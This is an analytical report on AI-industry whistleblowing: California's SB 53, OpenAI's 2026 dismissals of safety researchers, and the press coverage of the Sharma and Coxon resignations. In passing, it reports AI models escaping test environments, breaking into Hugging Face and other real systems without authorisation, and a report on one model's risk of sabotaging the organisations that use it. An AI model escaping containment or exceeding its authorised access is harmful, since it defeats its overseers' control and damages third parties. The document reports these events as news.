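| Amendment to the annual defence bill, US Senate | Grassley and Senator Chris Coons introduced it in June 2026; Congress was still working on the defence bill in early December |
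| Great American AI Act, Congress | Still a draft in August 2026 |

SB 53 is a slimmed-down version of SB 1047, as Bloomberg Law's *AI Whistleblower Measure Approved by California Senate Panel* (2025) explains. Legislators narrowed it further to meet opposition, and an analysis for the California Assembly lists a requirement for independent audits from 2030 among the provisions removed. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025).

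California already protected employees who report lawbreaking. SB 53 gives them more to report by placing new duties on AI companies. The largest must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and not make materially false statements about those risks. Any employee can report a breach. Staff responsible for dealing with critical safety incidents can also report a catastrophic risk when nobody has broken a law. There must be a risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage, and it must arise in one of a few listed ways, such as an AI system escaping human control.

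The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* objects that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not qualify, and that few people can estimate a death toll for a new technology. It also notes that contractors, who do much of the safety testing, get no protection, and that the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000. Employees can also sue, which may worry a company more than the fine. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing who qualifies.

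SB 53's most important limit for insider warnings is who can receive them. The law protects reports to the state's attorney general, to a federal authority or to certain people inside the company. It does not cover posts on X or interviews with reporters, so an employee who posted a thread like Leike's today would get no protection from SB 53 for posting it. The California Legislature also exempted the protected reports from the state's public records law, so the public may never hear of them.

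Grassley's bill has a lower threshold for protection. It would cover AI employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. Sayidali and colleagues call it the strongest of the federal proposals. The defence-bill version would also cover contractors.

But Congress could also weaken what California has done. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes one plan to override state AI laws, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes another, from September. Whether SB 53's whistleblower rules would survive depends on the final wording.

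In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. The request followed an accident rather than a resignation. OpenAI's own models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

### The October 2026 dismissals

Shortly before Leike left, OpenAI fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, The Decoder reported. Aschenbrenner later said he would have got only a warning if he had not written a memo about the company's security. In *OpenAI #8*, Zvi finds this account damning if true.

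On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three more safety researchers. The Journal later named them: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) quotes the company's statement that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 9 October, OpenAI called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

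The researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They wrote that they had followed the company's working norms and were not the source of a leak to the press. They argued that if conduct that was normal a month earlier now led to sudden dismissal, everyone at OpenAI would be "left guessing where the line is".

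Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but got no details, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on making sure AI systems can still be monitored, and according to the letter, he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

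The two accounts could both be partly true. The three may have broken a written rule while doing what their colleagues normally did, and the dispute would then be over whether OpenAI enforced the rule fairly. Outsiders cannot tell, because OpenAI has not explained what information the three shared or which rule it says they broke. In 2024, Vox could check Altman's account against signed papers within days, but nobody has published anything comparable about the 2026 dismissals.

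SB 53 might not have helped the three either, because METR is a private organisation and talking to it is not the same as reporting to the attorney general. The signers of the right-to-warn letter had asked for protected access to this kind of independent expert. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other organisations would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. This can't be credited to the researchers' letter, which had urged OpenAI to keep a promise it had already made.

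### Can a smaller warning change more?

Leike's thread had modest reach, but OpenAI changed its exit papers within a week of it. Coxon's thread had more than 16 times as many views. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that people close to the negotiations told Semafor that Coxon's thread largely motivated a Senate safety bill. The bill is still under negotiation, but if it passes, it could matter far more than the change at OpenAI.

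A warning that reaches fewer people can change more, at least for a while. The events of May 2024 suggest this happens when the demand is narrow, one company can meet it without giving up much, and documents make the problem hard to deny. None of these conditions requires 100 million views. Wide reach probably helps more with a law or treaty on superintelligence, because many legislators need to agree.

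It is less clear that Leike's thread deserves the credit. Piper's report came out the same day and relied on documents that Leike hadn't mentioned. The departures probably drew attention to her story, but Kokotajlo's refusal to sign might have led to the same outcome without them. OpenAI may also have been worried about recruiting, since few people want to join a company that can take back their shares. The link to SB 53 is even weaker, because Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, had introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, three months before Leike resigned.

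One case isn't enough to separate these causes, and this one is well known partly because the company gave way. A fair test would also have to include cases where reporters published documents about AI companies to no effect.

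## Mrinank Sharma's resignation letter, February 2026

Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic on 9 February 2026 and posted his farewell letter to colleagues on X before going in for his last day. He led the company's Safeguards Research Team, which studied how to stop people misusing its chatbot, Claude. Unlike Jan Leike, who had accused OpenAI two years earlier of putting products ahead of safety, Sharma accused nobody of anything specific. AI was also only one of the dangers he had in mind, though both points would have been hard to tell from the headlines alone.

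### What Sharma wrote

Sharma republished the full letter in a Substack post, *Why I Left Anthropic*. He begins with thanks, praising his colleagues' kindness, brilliance and willingness to "stand for what is good". He writes that he achieved what he wanted at Anthropic. He says he studied sycophancy, which is chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with users, built defences against people using AI for bioterrorism, and wrote one of the first AI safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. He says he is especially proud of his recent work on transparency inside the company and of a final project on how AI assistants could "make us less human".

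He then gives his reasons for leaving. "The world is in peril," he writes, and "not just from AI" but also from bioweapons and "a whole series of interconnected crises" already under way. In a footnote, he says that some people call this the "poly-crisis" and recommends a book of philosophy about it. He thinks humanity is approaching a threshold where its wisdom must grow as much as its power to affect the world. He gives no way to measure either wisdom or power, so nobody could check whether the world had crossed this threshold the way scientists can check for 1.5°C of warming.

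He also writes that it is hard to let "our values govern our actions". He says he has seen this in himself, at Anthropic, where "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", and in society at large. He does not explain what the pressures were or who applied them.

He did not know what he would do next, but he hoped to take a poetry degree, devote himself to "courageous speech" and do more coaching and community work. He ended the letter with a poem by William Stafford. On X, he added that he was moving back to Britain to become "invisible" for a while.

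Sharma does not mention superintelligence or human extinction in the letter, and he does not call for a law or treaty. In Entman's terms, he describes a problem but says little about its cause, who is to blame or what anyone should do, so reporters had to leave those parts out or supply them themselves.

### Where the quotation stops

Many headlines quoted the words "world is in peril" but left out "not just from AI", which comes just after. Two examples are Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* and Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026). Every word in them is accurate, but the only clue to the source of the peril is Sharma's job, so readers will naturally assume that it comes from AI.

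Other outlets stated that assumption explicitly. The Independent described Sharma as "worried about the dangers posed by AI" in the subheading of *AI safety expert quits Anthropic*. The Indian broadcaster NDTV wrote that he had resigned "citing AI safety concerns and conflicts with organisational values" in the subheading of *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'*. NE Herald's *'World in peril'* also describes him as "citing AI safety concerns".

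A few headlines kept the wider meaning. The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises* conveys it in two words, "Global Crises". The Hans India's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Mrinank Sharma Quits, Chooses Poetry Over Tech* goes on to mention "Concerns About World's Future". So lack of space doesn't explain why the others dropped it. Editors probably thought a safety researcher afraid of AI made a clearer story than one afraid of many crises at once.

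The phrase "dangers posed by AI" is incomplete but not false, because AI was on Sharma's list. Most of the articles also quoted his line about interconnected crises further down, and The Independent put it in the second sentence, so people who read past the headline could usually tell what he meant.

Some articles introduced new errors. Global News wrote that the crises ranged from bioterrorism to "the industry's 'sycophancy'". Sharma had listed sycophancy as a subject he had worked on, not as one of the crises, and he meant flattery by chatbots, not by the industry. Business Today (2026) merged two of his sentences and wrote that the world faced a "threshold" of interconnected crises. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk* has one of the more sober headlines, but the article puts "global risks intensify" in quotation marks,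 and that phrase isn't in the letter.

### How a remark about everyone became a charge against Anthropic

Sharma's sentence about values covered himself, his employer and society, but Business Today and NDTV both ended the quotation at his employer. The cut makes a remark about how people in general behave sound much more like a complaint about one company. Semafor narrowed it further by writing that "the safety team" faced the pressures, where Sharma had written "the organization". The American Bazaar read him as insinuating that Anthropic did not live up to its public statements about safety.

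That reading is possible, since he did include the company. He also put himself first, which is an odd way to begin an accusation.

Reporters disagreed about why Sharma left. Elliott, in *AI safety boss claims 'world is in peril'*, an article for British radio station LBC, gave the pressures as a reason. Agarwal (2026), in *Anthropic AI engineer quits to pursue career in poetry*, said he left to pursue poetry. CNN reported that he didn't say why. Sharma explained that he wanted work that felt "fully in my integrity", but an outsider can't tell from this what had gone wrong.

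News outlets reported speculation that Sharma's resignation was connected to Claude Opus 4.6, a model Anthropic had released a few days earlier. NDTV wrote that "online users" suspected a rush to release it had compromised safety, and in another paragraph credited a similar theory to "tech experts and commentators". Business Today attributed the idea to "industry observers". Neither outlet named any of these people, and Sharma had not mentioned the model.

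Some readers also mistook a report Anthropic published on 10 February for a reply to Sharma. The report covered the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage the organisations using it. South First's *A coincidence that felt consequential* (2026) found no public evidence that it was a reply. Anthropic had promised such reports when it launched an earlier model, Opus 4.5.

In his Substack post later that week, Sharma wrote that he had only wanted to say goodbye honestly, and had not expected so many people to share the letter or podcasts and news programmes to invite him on. He then began a period of silence without explaining what he had meant. Hinton, by contrast, had corrected The New York Times within hours when he thought it had misrepresented his reasons for leaving Google.

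### Anthropic's correction

In their headlines, NDTV called Sharma the "Head Of AI Safety", The Deep Dive called him "Safety Head" and Elliott called him a "safety boss". Anthropic objected in a statement to CNN, which published it on 11 February in *AI researchers are sounding the alarm on their way out the door* (CNN, 2026). The company said that it was grateful for his research, but that he was not its head of safety and had not been in charge of its broader safeguards.

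His actual job was to lead one research team, which Anthropic had formed early in 2025, according to Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*. The difference affects how worrying his departure should be, because a head of safety would probably know about every serious safety decision in the company, while the leader of a research team might see only some of them. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making him sound less important, but Sharma had claimed no grander title for himself. Still, he was not a minor figure. Elliott quotes Ethan Perez, another AI safety researcher, who called Sharma's work "critical" to making Anthropic and other AI companies safer.

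### Several departures, one story

Bundling means reporting separate events together as examples of one trend. Sharma's letter was especially easy to bundle because it was vague enough to fit almost any trend, and because several other people were leaving AI companies at the time.

| Who left | Company | What is known about the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic | He wanted work that better fitted his values, and made no specific complaint |
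| Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI | She objected to the company's plans for advertising in ChatGPT |
| Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba | xAI, which they co-founded | Unclear; their farewells were friendly, and Elon Musk described a reorganisation |
| Ryan Beiermeister | OpenAI | The company fired her in January for alleged sex discrimination, which she denies; she had opposed a planned "adult mode" |

Hitzig's case was the clearest. She left on the same Monday as Sharma, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026), and explained why in a New York Times essay two days later. She worried that people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, believing it had no ulterior motive. She did not think advertising was wrong in itself, and OpenAI had promised to label ads and keep them from influencing answers, but she expected ad revenue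 to give the company strong reasons to break its own rules.

That is a warning about manipulation by a business, and a regulator could respond to it with rules on advertising. It has little to do with bioweapons or a world in peril. Yet the headline of Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* continues "Warning 'The World Is in Peril'", as if several people had written what only Sharma wrote. Like CNN, Entrepreneur wrongly dated his letter to Tuesday instead of Monday, probably because it drew on CNN's article.

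Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) acknowledges that the reasons vary, but says the "throughline" is that people responsible for keeping AI safe "are departing over ethical concerns". This describes Hitzig well enough and Sharma loosely, but not Wu and Ba, whose farewells Tech Brew itself calls amicable-sounding. MediaPost's *Anthropic, xAI Execs Disconnect From AI Ethical Concerns To Face Reality* quotes a passage in which Wu was enthusiastic about how much a small team could do with AI. CNN was more careful with the details, noting that the xAI founders' reasons were unclear and that turnover in Silicon Valley is always high, but it had already introduced the departures as part of a "wave" of people "loudly ringing the alarm bell".

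Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) grouped Sharma's letter with even more warnings, including a post on X by Hieu Pham, an OpenAI employee, who wrote that he finally felt "the existential threat that AI is posing". It also included an essay about AI and jobs by the entrepreneur Matt Shumer, which drew 56 million views in 36 hours, many times more than Sharma's letter. But Axios noted that most people at the AI companies were still optimistic, and that the subject "hardly registers in the White House and Congress".

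Grouping departures together is reasonable when the reasons match. If five researchers at different companies each concluded independently that their employer was being reckless, that would be much better evidence than one. In these roundups, one departure came from a broad unease about the world, one from a dispute over advertising, and one was a contested dismissal. Nobody had explained the other two. Grouping them doesn't make any one of the complaints more likely to be true. To show a trend, a reporter would also need to know how many safety researchers normally leave each month, and none of the roundups gives a figure.

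### The mockery, and what it missed

Some of the harshest coverage described the letter more accurately than the alarmed headlines did. Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation* called it "extreme vagueposting" and said Sharma was deeply concerned about "something". Its reporter found that the book in the footnote promotes a philosophy called "CosmoErotic Humanism", and that the author's name, David J. Temple, is a pseudonym for a group of writers. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* suggested that, for once, somebody should have let ChatGPT write the letter. It also quoted an X user who thought the AI safety resignation letter had become "a distinct literary genre".

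Landymore fairly complained that the letter was "painfully devoid of specifics" and argued that a departing employee who drops enough hints will probably get a few headlines. Sharma named no unsafe product, bad decision or broken promise, so he gave Anthropic nothing to answer and regulators nothing to investigate. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Warns Its Unprecedented ‘Archive of Human Candor’ Is Dangerous* made the same point by comparing Sharma with Hitzig, whom it credited with warning of "something real and imminent".

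But all three critics overlooked the second footnote, attached to the line about pressures at Anthropic. There Sharma writes that he had covered the subject in more detail in two internal documents, one about planning for "Ambiguous and High-Risk Worlds" and the other about strengthening the company's safety mission through transparency and accountability. He writes that he would have liked to share them but couldn't because of confidentiality agreements.

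Because the documents were confidential, the missing details are poor evidence that Sharma had none. He had also written the letter for colleagues, some of whom may have read both documents. The confidentiality doesn't show that the documents contained anything alarming, since companies commonly keep internal documents confidential. This is a much weaker restriction than OpenAI's old lifelong ban on criticism.

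The public could learn from the letter that an experienced researcher who admired his colleagues thought Anthropic faced constant pressure to compromise, but not what the pressure was, whether the company had given in to it, or how likely he thought a catastrophe was.

In January, Sharma had helped publish a study of one of his worries. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for cases where the chatbot might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgements on the user's behalf or take over personal decisions. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, and were more common when people discussed relationships and other personal matters. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it, making comments such as "it wasn't me".

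Chat logs rarely show what people do next, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for harm. Among conversations that users had chosen to rate, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell why. Users also rated these conversations more favorably than average, so training a chatbot to please people could make the problem worse.

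The study also helps explain the footnote that Gizmodo found funny. Sharma and colleagues cite Temple for the idea that people who let AI make their judgements and choices could become "substrates" through which it lives. They call this an existential risk, "the death of our humanity", which could happen without AI killing anyone.

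## Jacob Coxon's resignation thread, September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on Tuesday 8 September 2026 and explained why in seven posts on X that evening. He was 27, had studied mathematics at Cambridge, and worked on pretraining, the stage at which an AI model learns from very large amounts of data. Five days later, his first post had 169 million views, although he was not already famous, as Geoffrey Hinton was when he left Google, and had not led a safety team, as Jan Leike and Mrinank Sharma had.

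### What the seven posts claimed

Coxon began by writing that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was "acting responsibly", and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Self-improving AI would design and train its own successors with little human help, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. In the second post, he predicted that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything", transform any field overnight and acquire "real power and resources".

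The third post became the most controversial. In it, Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that many executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private. He added, without giving an argument, "No other human activity poses this level of danger." This ranks AI above nuclear weapons and the burning of fossil fuels, a much stronger claim than Hinton's remark in 2023 that AI "might end up being more urgent" than climate change.

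His sentence about killing everyone is a claim about what AI developers believe, so it could be true even if the developers are wrong. Colleagues could confirm it by reporting what they and their co-workers thought, but that would not confirm the danger itself.

The rest of the thread is about why companies keep building AI and what should change. Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought people at Anthropic had, but that they felt they must reach superintelligence first because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that should not start in "a private company's Slack", a workplace chat program. He was optimistic about agreements between American companies to slow down, but thought preventing a global race might take "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". He ended by urging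 researchers at the companies to "call for different conditions".

Unlike Sharma's letter, this is a complete frame in Entman's terms, with a problem, a cause, two companies to blame and a remedy.

### Four months at Anthropic

Coxon wrote that he had spent three years doing research "at both OpenAI and Anthropic". That was his total at the two companies, and nearly all of it was at OpenAI. He was at Anthropic for four months, according to Axios' *Scoop*, which is based on an interview with him. Some reports got this wrong. The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), a reprinted Associated Press story, refers to what he saw "in 3 years of working at the lab".

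Critics thought Coxon had worked at Anthropic for less than the four months he stated. The political scientist Ian Bremmer replied on X that he was surprised at such a definite conclusion "after six weeks on the job" (reproduced in Osterhout, 2026, *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*). The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, repeats a report that Coxon joined in July, which would mean he stayed ten weeks at most. Coxon's figure is consistent with his statement that he left two months before his equity would have vested, which takes six months at Anthropic.

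He therefore gave up his stake in a company that was preparing to go public and hoping for a $2 trillion valuation. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. This partly counters the suspicion that his warning was meant to promote his employer. But he kept his equity in OpenAI, so he still had money in one of the two companies he criticised.

Coxon also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about what it would do later, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" or "skip steps in the oversight process". He said much the same to The Wall Street Journal, whose article the Greek newspaper To Vima republished. He had left OpenAI for Anthropic because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, and he found the company's efforts earnest. But he had concluded that no company could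 responsibly build AI that outperforms people at a wide range of tasks unless governments stepped in or the whole industry slowed down. He thought things "could be out of control already" by the end of 2027.

This is hard to reconcile with "Neither company is acting responsibly", unless he meant that taking part in the race is irresponsible however carefully a company does it. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reads him roughly this way. She points out that he called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure on it, but not fake.

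Leike had complained about a past problem, his team's struggle to get computing power. Coxon disclosed no comparable decision. His brief stay matters less for a warning like his, because four months is long enough to learn how colleagues talk about the race, though not to see how a company behaves over several product releases. He could have cited Anthropic's publicly known decision in February, before he joined, to drop a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks, which The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports. The company argued that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry, and Coxon left over essentially the same reasoning.

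### The first day

The Journal published its exclusive before Coxon's thread. Sceptics noticed an 18-minute gap, according to paddo, who takes it as a sign of a press embargo, in which a newspaper gets a story early and agrees when to publish. Coxon's first post went up at 8:04 pm in New York, so the article must have appeared at about 7:46. Three accounts that post about AI policy shared the thread with their own comments within 15 minutes.

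Evan Hubinger, who led Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, known as alignment science, replied at 9:27 pm. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, and "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces his post and those of several other researchers, with the times they appeared.

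Samuel Marks, who led another Anthropic safety team, also published a thread. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that Marks was writing in a personal capacity. Marks said that more senior employees were more worried, and that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Joe Benton, also at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

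Jason Wolfe of OpenAI joined in at 12:42 am. He did not know how likely literal extinction was, but he called the pace of development "frankly terrifying". Stanciuc's article for The Next Web was online by 3:33 am. The news agency AFP had published a report by breakfast time in New York, and Fortune published Nolan's at 10:35 am.

More researchers posted on Wednesday. Anna Wang of Anthropic, who had worked at Google DeepMind, wrote at 12:15 pm that Coxon's view was "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, wrote at 5:24 pm that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1 percent better chance of surviving. Alex Turner, who had left DeepMind in June, also supported Coxon.

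By then the story was moving to magazines and television. TIME published Booth's (2026) interview with Coxon, *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, at 4:21 pm. That night, Coxon told CNN's Anderson Cooper that he was frightened less by what AI models can do now than by the idea of AI making "itself more intelligent". Hinton, whose warning in 2023 had opened this run of departures, reacted to Coxon's on the BBC's Newsnight the same day and, according to Zeteo, called a 10 percent chance of extinction a reasonable estimate.

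Politicians in the United States and Britain responded within about two days. Anthropic's official statement was much blander than its researchers' posts and described its safeguards as among the strongest in the industry. OpenAI declined several outlets' requests for comment.

On Sunday 13 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed. paddo argues that Amodei agreed with Coxon about the problem but not the remedy, because Coxon had raised the idea of a temporary ban while Amodei wanted to slow development without halting it. That reading is fair, but Coxon had also written hopefully about pacing agreements between American companies, so the two were closer than it suggests.

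### How far the posts travelled

Articles about the thread recorded its view count at different times. Forlini (2026), an AI reporter at Fortune, gave a figure on Thursday afternoon. Osterhout and Geudens (2026) embedded the first post in their articles, including *What will actually cause AI to ‘kill all humans’*, and this preserved its view count. The older figures come from Lichtenberg.

| Post | Views | When counted | Source |
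|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, May 2024 | 6.1 million | Published 10 September 2026; date of count unknown | Lichtenberg |
| Sharma, February 2026 | About 1 million | 48 hours after posting | Lichtenberg |
| Coxon, first post | Over 115 million | 9 September 2026 | Axios |
| Coxon, first post | Over 150 million | 10 September | Forlini |
| Coxon, first post | 167 million | 12 September | Geudens |
| Coxon, first post | 169 million | 13 September | paddo |
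| Coxon, first post | 169 million | 15 September | Osterhout |
| Coxon, third post | 24.1 million | 10 September | Zeteo |
| Hubinger's reply | 40.2 million | 10 September | Zeteo |

When Forlini's article appeared, about 44 hours after Coxon's first post, the post had roughly 150 times as many views as Sharma's had after 48 hours. This is the fairest comparison because both counts cover about two days. Coxon's post had about 28 times as many views as Leike's, but that comparison is less certain because the posts are more than two years apart.

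About two thirds of the final total came by the end of Wednesday, and the first wave of television interviews came too late to have caused most of it. The count hardly changed after Saturday, so Amodei's remark on Sunday can't explain the total.

Coxon's first post accuses two companies of recklessness but does not mention extinction. It had over 150 million views when his third post, which claims that AI could kill everyone, had 24.1 million. Hubinger's reply quoted the third post and had more views than it did, so many people may have first seen the claim through him. Osterhout's copy of the first post shows 791,000 likes, or fewer than one for every 200 views.

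### Why this warning and not the others?

Lichtenberg thinks the difference was mostly timing, since people had been making similar arguments for years. But Matt Shumer's essay on AI and jobs spread very widely on X in the same week as Sharma's letter, so the public mood that month doesn't fully explain why the letter didn't spread as widely.

paddo considers support from current Anthropic researchers the main cause. They confirmed what Coxon had written, and one added a number. Nobody did this for Sharma, whose letter contained no specific claim to confirm. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called the replies a preference cascade, meaning that people said publicly what they had long believed because others were saying it.

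Hubinger's 40.2 million views make this explanation plausible. But he replied 83 minutes after the first post, and nobody has published the thread's view count at that time. If it already had millions of views, the replies may have been as much a result of its reach as a cause of it. Wang and Thomas posted 16 and 21 hours after Coxon, when a very large number of people had already seen his thread. paddo also lists OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among those who backed Coxon, but Pachocki called for "extreme caution" on Sunday 6 September, two days before the thread. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), he wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes.

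Coxon's colleagues had already issued a public warning in July. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of the leading AI companies, warns of "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing AI development. The statement had 1,134 signatures on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), more than 1,200 a day later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*) and more than 1,300 by 9 September.

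The signatories include Amodei, Pachocki, Coxon and the chief scientist of Meta AI. Leike, who had moved to Anthropic since his own resignation, also signed. The letter had far more senior support than Coxon's thread did, so insider support alone can't be enough to draw 100 million views to a warning. A warning may also need a single person with a story, or blunter language than the letter's main text, which does not mention death or extinction.

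The statement could still have helped Coxon indirectly. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he had signed it partly because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. Agreeing with a colleague on X takes less courage once more than a thousand employees and several of their bosses have signed such a statement. By contrast, when Leike resigned in 2024, people who left OpenAI still risked their equity if they criticised the company.

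Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Both companies paused some of their testing. Coxon called one of the incidents a warning shot, and Marks also cited the incidents. Hinton, Leike and Sharma had no comparable incidents to cite, so they had to ask readers to imagine an AI system getting out of control.

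The incidents probably also made newsrooms more willing to run further stories about AI, the effect Hardy discussed. There was plenty of other AI news, too. Sam Altman had warned G20 officials about cybersecurity the week before. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI briefed reporters on a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models and told them it had begun training a much more powerful one.

**Hostility to data centres.** Lichtenberg himself thinks the public had turned against the industry for other reasons. He cites polls by Heatmap, Echelon Insights and Gallup that found majority opposition to data centres for the first time in February and March 2026. By September, 64 percent of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey did not think building them rapidly was good, and 77 percent worried about higher electricity prices. In two other polls, at least 71 percent opposed having one in their area.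 Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of the year. The Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania both welcomed the industry, then moved to pause or restrict it.

Hostility to data centres could explain why people were ready to believe the worst of AI companies, and why Coxon's accusation spread further than his extinction claim. It explains the political reaction better than it explains the view count. Worrying about an electricity bill is very different from worrying about extinction, Coxon did not mention data centres, and Lichtenberg cites no survey that asked whether the same people shared or believed the thread. The July letter also came out after opinion had changed, so hostility to data centres can't have been enough on its own either.

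Coxon's thread launched with an article in the Journal, which gave other newsrooms a story from a trusted outlet to follow, with details that weren't in the posts. Neither Leike nor Sharma had an exclusive ready to run in a national newspaper, though Vox published its report on OpenAI's contracts on the day of Leike's thread. The New York Times published Hinton's warning in 2023, but no comparable view count exists for it, so his case is little help in judging whether a newspaper launch increases views.

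Goertzel, a veteran AI researcher who rejects many of the standard arguments for AI doom, makes the most detailed accusation that the thread was part of a paid or organised campaign. His *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) calls it part of "a well orchestrated media manipulation strategy". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members consider AI the greatest danger to humanity. Goertzel says that in 2021, before working on the most advanced AI models, Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college for people who want to change politics. He also says Coxon received a $20,159 scholarship the next year from a foundation that is one of the movement's main funders, though he concedes that the exact sum is "online gossip at this point".

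If this is right, Coxon was worried about AI before he joined either company, and stories that presented him as a programmer shocked by his own work are misleading. But the 2022 scholarship doesn't show that anyone paid to spread his 2026 thread. Goertzel himself thinks Coxon's fears seem "heartfelt", and paddo finds the funding claims weak.

An organised campaign could have paid X to promote the post or paid influencers to write about it. Only Coxon could have seen the views from paid promotion separately, and X could not have distinguished views generated by influencers' posts from other ordinary views. Three accounts shared the thread within 15 minutes, which suggests that some people knew it was coming. But neither critic shows that anyone was paid, and friends in a movement would share a post like this without payment.

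The thread may have been lucky in its early spread on X, as Lichtenberg allows. This explanation is the hardest to rule out because only X has data on where the early views came from, and nobody can post the same thread again under the same conditions to see whether it does as well.

Lichtenberg gives the wording of Coxon's thread too little credit when he calls Leike's "nearly identical" to it. Leike complained that one company was neglecting safety, while Coxon accused two companies of gambling with everyone's lives and gave a date by which people in the industry feared the worst. Sharma was vaguer than either. A reader could understand Coxon's first post in a few seconds without knowing who he was.

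The available evidence can't separate the effect of the July letter from that of the security incidents, because both came between Sharma's departure and Coxon's, and the incidents helped prompt the letter. Separating them would require a similar resignation at a time when only one of the two had happened. The evidence also can't separate the effect of the newspaper launch from that of the colleagues' support, because the two came within about 100 minutes of each other. Hour-by-hour view counts from X would help with this.

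### Too vague, or too precise?

Some critics objected that nobody could test Coxon and his colleagues' claims. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026) called the warnings "vague" and "impossible to validate or appraise". Axios published them anyway because it thought Congress should know what AI's creators feared, and because the researchers could see models that the public could not.

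Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, tries to break the claim into parts by treating risk as a hazard multiplied by what is exposed to it and how vulnerable that is. The exposure is enormous because it includes every human life and all later generations. But the hazard is just "AI", which he finds far too imprecise a term for discussing extinction. He also mocks Marks's phrase "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" and asks what could be similarly bad.

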